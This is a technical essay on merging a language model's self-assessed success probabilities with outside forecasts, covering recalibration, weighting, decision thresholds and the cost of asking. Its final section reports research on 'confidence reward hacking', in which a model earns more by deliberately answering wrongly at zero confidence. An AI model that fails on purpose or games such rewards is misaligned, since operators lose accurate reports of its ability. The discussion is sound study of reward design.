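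Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proposed recalibrating the average with the cumulative beta distribution. When both of its parameters are 1, the average doesn't change. When both are 2, an average of 0.8 becomes 0.90 and an average of 0.2 becomes 0.10. The two-number correction above works in much the same way and is easier to fit. Logistic regression can also use forecasts without probabilities, as Kamstra and Kennedy point out, so a bare "yes" from the model can enter as 1 and a "no" as 0.

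In the 1,000-task example, recalibration turns the model's 0.9 and 0.6 into 0.68 and 0.42. The table shows how each method then scores on those tasks.

| Method | Numbers estimated for merging | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Outside forecast alone | 0 | 0.2000 |
| Fixed average | 0 | 0.2018 |
| Weighted average, w = 0.21 | 1 | 0.1981 |
| Recalibrated average | 2 | 0.1945 |
| Logistic regression | 3 | 0.1945 |

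The fixed average does slightly worse than ignoring the model. The best weighted average achieves only about a third of the improvement that logistic regression does, because its forecast can't fall outside the range between the two it combines.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) notes that the ideal is to combine the information behind the forecasts, not the forecasts. An operator with thousands of tasks can come close by putting the difficulty ratings, past results and self-assessment into one model. With a few hundred tasks, it is safer to merge two finished forecasts.

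### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting proved that any average of two different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. In their simulation, the chance of success depends on two independent quantities, and each forecaster sees only one of them. Suppose both quantities are standard normal and the true chance of success is Φ(first + second), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A forecaster who sees a 1 correctly states 0.76. If both forecasters see a 1, the average is still 0.76, but the true chance is 0.98 because their evidence is independent.

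The general result takes four steps:

1. For a calibrated forecast, Cov(y, f1) = Var(f1), and the same holds for f2.
2. The covariance of the outcome with the average is therefore ½[Var(f1) + Var(f2)].
3. The variance of the average is smaller, at ½[Var(f1) + Var(f2)] − ¼Var(f1 − f2).
4. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of the outcome on the average, 1 + Var(f1 − f2) / (4 × variance of the average).

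The slope is above 1 whenever the forecasts differ, so success rates vary more than the average forecast does. In the 1,000-task example the slope is 1.68, so the success rate rises by about 17 percentage points when the average forecast rises by 10.

Merging can also produce overconfidence. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a statistical model to infer how reliable each of several language models is and combine their answers. It reports an average confidence of 0.991 in the combined answers, but only 76.9% were right. The language models agreed on wrong answers more often than independent models would, so the method counted some evidence several times.

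Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, adjust for shared evidence by multiplying the forecasters' average log-odds by a number, a. With two forecasts and a base rate of 50%, a = 1 suits forecasts based on identical evidence and a = 2 suits those based on entirely separate evidence. Their method beat several common ones on 69 geopolitical events with over 1,300 forecasters. But pushing an average towards 0 or 1 isn't always right, so the operator should estimate a from past tasks.

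### Equal weights and small samples

Simple averages often beat weighted combinations in practice, even though the best weights can't do worse than equal ones in theory. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of examples. In the M4 forecasting competition, for instance, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

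The usual explanation is that estimated weights contain errors. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) discusses the clearest case, in which the best weight on each of two forecasts is one half, so estimating it can only add noise. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) summarises research showing that even when the best weights are unequal, estimated weights are often further from them than equal weights are.

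The 1,000-task example shows how large a record the operator would need. Using the wrong weight w instead of the best weight w* raises the Brier score by

(w − w*)² × average of (f1 − f2)²

Here w* is 0.21 and the average squared difference between the forecasts is 0.044, so using equal weights instead of w* adds 0.0037 to the mean squared error. An estimate of w from 60 tasks has a standard error of about 0.30, so it is typically about as far from 0.21 as the equal weight of 0.5 is. With fewer than about 60 tasks, equal weights would therefore do better on average than estimated ones.

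However, giving the self-assessment no weight makes the combined forecast only 0.0019 worse. The outside forecast alone would beat estimated weights until the record had about 120 tasks, and it beats equal weights however large the record is. Equal weights work best when the forecasts are about equally accurate, and a model's self-assessment is often much less accurate than a good outside forecast. An operator with a small record should start with no weight on the self-assessment and increase it as evidence accumulates. A penalised regression, which shrinks β2 towards zero, does this automatically.

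### Averaging confidence with agreement

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested a fixed average of stated confidence and answer agreement on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered the trivia questions and stated its confidence, v. It then answered each question three more times, and the researchers recorded the share of new answers that matched the original, s. The combined score was q = (v + s)/2. Agreement is an external predictor, so this is a small test of combining self-assessment with external prediction.

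| | DeepSeek, AUC | DeepSeek, Brier score | Sonnet, AUC | Sonnet, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Agreement | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Average of both | 0.973 | 0.040 | 0.926 | 0.069 |

Averaging seemed to help DeepSeek and harm Sonnet, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change in AUC ran from −0.029 to 0.086 for DeepSeek and from −0.089 to 0.063 for Sonnet. DeepSeek made only nine errors on the 99 questions and Sonnet only eight, so the study could have missed a useful gain or a serious loss.

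Agreement was a weak predictor partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three new answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The matching rule, which had marked some correct answers wrong, may also have missed some agreement. Sonnet's agreement scores had a calibration error of 0.144, compared with 0.048 for its stated confidence, and averaging the two without recalibration gave an error of 0.075.

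A larger study, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026), got a much better result from the same average. It tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives average AUCs.

| | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, two answers | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
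| Agreement, two answers | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Average of both, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |

Averaging the two signals from two answers outperformed using stated confidence alone from eight answers. Almost any weight between the extremes gave nearly the same AUC, so equal weights lost little. Combining the signals helped most where they were least correlated, in mathematics and with few answers.

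The studies may differ because stated confidence was already a better predictor in one than in the other. Its AUC was about 0.95 on trivia in Meyer and colleagues' study, which left little room for improvement, but only about 0.7 in Del and colleagues' study. Del and colleagues' result also suggests that stated confidence adds a lot of information beyond agreement between two answers. It doesn't show how much confidence would add to a difficulty rating or another model's forecast, because the study included neither.

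### When added information changes a decision

The operator gains from a better forecast only when it changes what the operator does. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure costs c, and declining earns nothing. A task with success probability p earns p − (1 − p)·c on average, so accepting it pays only if

p > c/(1 + c)

If a failure costs 7/3, the threshold is 0.70. On the 1,000 tasks, the operator could decide in three ways:

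- With the outside forecast alone, the operator accepts the 500 tasks at 0.8. There are 400 successes and 100 failures, which earn 400 − 100 × 7/3 = 166.7.
- With both forecasts, the operator accepts only the 400 tasks where the outside forecast is 0.8 and the model says 0.9, since the other three groups succeed 60% of the time or less. They earn 340 − 60 × 7/3 = 200.
- By obeying the model, the operator accepts all 700 tasks with a self-assessment of 0.9. They earn 475 − 225 × 7/3 = −50.

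If the penalty for a failure is 1, the threshold falls to 0.50. Using the outside forecast alone, the operator again selects the 500 tasks at 0.8, which now earn 400 − 100 = 300. Adding the self-assessment splits these tasks into groups with success rates of 85% and 60%, both above the threshold. The other two groups, at 45% and 32.5%, are below it. The operator therefore makes the same choices and earns the same 300.

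| Information used | Failure costs 7/3 | Failure costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside forecast alone | 166.7 | 300 |
| Both forecasts | 200 | 300 |
| Self-assessment at face value | −50 | 200 |
| Self-assessment, recalibrated | 0 | 250 |

An operator who takes the model's predictions at face value would accept every task, because 0.6 is above the lower threshold, and would earn 200. Recalibration lowers 0.6 to 0.42, so the operator accepts only the 700 tasks the model rated 0.9 and earns 475 − 225 = 250. Recalibration also lowers 0.9 to 0.68, so at the higher cost the operator declines every task and avoids the loss.

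The self-assessment contains the same information in both columns, but it changes decisions here only if the threshold is between 0.325 and 0.45 or between 0.60 and 0.85. These ranges correspond to failure costs between 0.48 and 0.82 and between 1.5 and 5.7. The gain is largest at a cost of 4, where using the outside forecast alone yields nothing and using both yields 100.

Even when the self-assessment is worth using, the operator shouldn't always defer to it. With a failure cost of 7/3, it changes the decision only for the 100 tasks that look easy from outside but get a 0.6 from the model, which the operator should now decline. The operator should still decline tasks that look hard, even when the model gives them a 0.9. Gondil's proposal to trust only the most confident refusal predictions should also be checked against the failure cost, because a fixed confidence level may not match the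 probability at which the decision should change.

### The price of asking

With a failure cost of 7/3 and $1 earned per success, the self-assessment adds $33.30 over 1,000 tasks, or 3.3 cents per task. If each self-assessment costs 5 cents, asking about every task costs $50 and leaves the operator $16.70 worse off than not asking.

But the operator doesn't need to ask about every task. When the outside forecast is 0.4, neither answer would bring the success rate above 70%, so the operator can decline the task without asking. Asking only about the other 500 tasks costs $25 and leaves a net gain of $8.30. If a failure costs $1, no answer changes the decision, so the self-assessment isn't worth buying at any price.

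Del and colleagues' method can quickly become expensive with reasoning models because every extra answer requires another complete chain of reasoning. The operator should also check whether spending the same money on a second model's forecast would produce a larger gain.

### A procedure for use

1. **Fix the costs.** Write down what a success, a failure, a declined task and a self-assessment are each worth, then calculate the threshold. Choosing the costs after seeing the results would make it easy to find some threshold at which the self-assessment looks useful.

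2. **Estimate the weights on held-out data.** Fit the recalibration and the weights on some tasks, and make decisions on others. Clements and Harvey note that the best way to combine forecasts is unknown in real applications, so the operator should compare methods by their log loss on the inner folds.

3. **Report the gain in payoff, with its uncertainty.** In the example, the gain of 33.3 has a standard error of about 17, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 66. This is much weaker evidence than the likelihood-ratio test gave on the same data, because the gain depends on only 100 tasks. Detecting a gain of this size with 80% probability would take nearly 2,000 tasks, compared with around 280 to detect the added information.

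The interval should also allow for errors in the weights. To do this, the operator can resample the whole record and repeat both the fitting and the decisions each time. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, the main method had a small advantage over a rival with weights fitted to graded answers, but the advantage was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for variation from refitting. In the example, logistic regression with one coefficient per forecast gives the 100 crucial tasks a 68% chance of success, just below the 70% threshold, so a small error in the weights could change the decision.

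4. **Let the weight vary by domain only where the data allow.** Del and colleagues found gains about twice as large in mathematics as elsewhere, so different weights may be justified. But β2 had a standard error of 0.086 with 1,000 tasks, and with 100 tasks in one domain it would be about 0.27. The operator can move each domain's estimate towards the overall one:

   domain weight = overall β2 + r × (domain estimate − overall β2), where r = τ²/(τ² + s²)

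Here s is the standard error of the domain's estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true weights across domains. If τ is 0.2 and a domain with 100 tasks has an estimate of 0.9, the operator should use about 0.62 instead, given the overall estimate of 0.46.

5. **Re-estimate when the model, the prompt or the mix of tasks changes.** A new model version can change both the self-assessments and the success rates, so the outside forecast needs checking too. A new mix of tasks can matter as much. In one comparison in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the calibration error was 0.18 on familiar kinds of task and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these to 0.10 and 0.18, but the gap remained.

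For gradual changes, the operator can give recent tasks more weight. Wang and colleagues warn that very short windows make the estimates noisy, and that simple averages often cope better with sudden changes. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) proposes updating the recalibration curve over time instead of fitting it once. After an abrupt change, such as a new model, the operator should give the self-assessment little or no weight until there are enough new results to estimate what its weight should be.

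### Training that rewards stated confidence

Developers can train a model with a reward that depends on both its answer and its stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that some of these rewards make deliberate failure profitable. One family pays the following for a stated confidence of c:

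- 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer
- −kc² for a wrong answer

If a model has a chance p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its average reward is p − k·p(1 − p). If it deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence, its reward is 0. With k = 2, the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.25, for example, an honest attempt earns −0.125 on average. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" and found that it can arise on practical datasets.

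Deliberate failure never increases a model's expected reward when k is 1 or less. With k = 1, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p². The k = 1 reward raised the AUC of Xuan and colleagues' search agent but halved its accuracy. An incentive to fail deliberately can't explain that drop, but a weak incentive to try might. A model with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.04 for attempting the question, compared with 0.20 if the reward depended only on being right.

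Another design gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.7 the penalty for a wrong answer is 7/3, which equals the operator's loss from a failure in the example. A model trained this way learns when to abstain for that particular penalty, so an operator with different losses would still need a probability.

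None of these rewards is for giving the operator new information. In the 1,000-task example, the recalibrated self-assessment has a Brier score of 0.226. If training led the model to judge tasks only by the difficulty outsiders can already see, its self-assessment could match the outside forecast and its score could improve to 0.200. The model would earn a higher reward, but the operator's payoff would fall from 200 to 166.7.

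Rewarding the model for how much its self-assessment improves the combined forecast would avoid this. Wang and colleagues describe contests in which only the best forecaster wins a prize. Forecasters in these contests do best by exaggerating their private information and playing down what everyone knows, which makes individual forecasts overconfident but improves their average. A model trained to improve a combined forecast might likewise give worse probabilities on its own, so the operator would have to recalibrate its answers and re-estimate their weight before using them.
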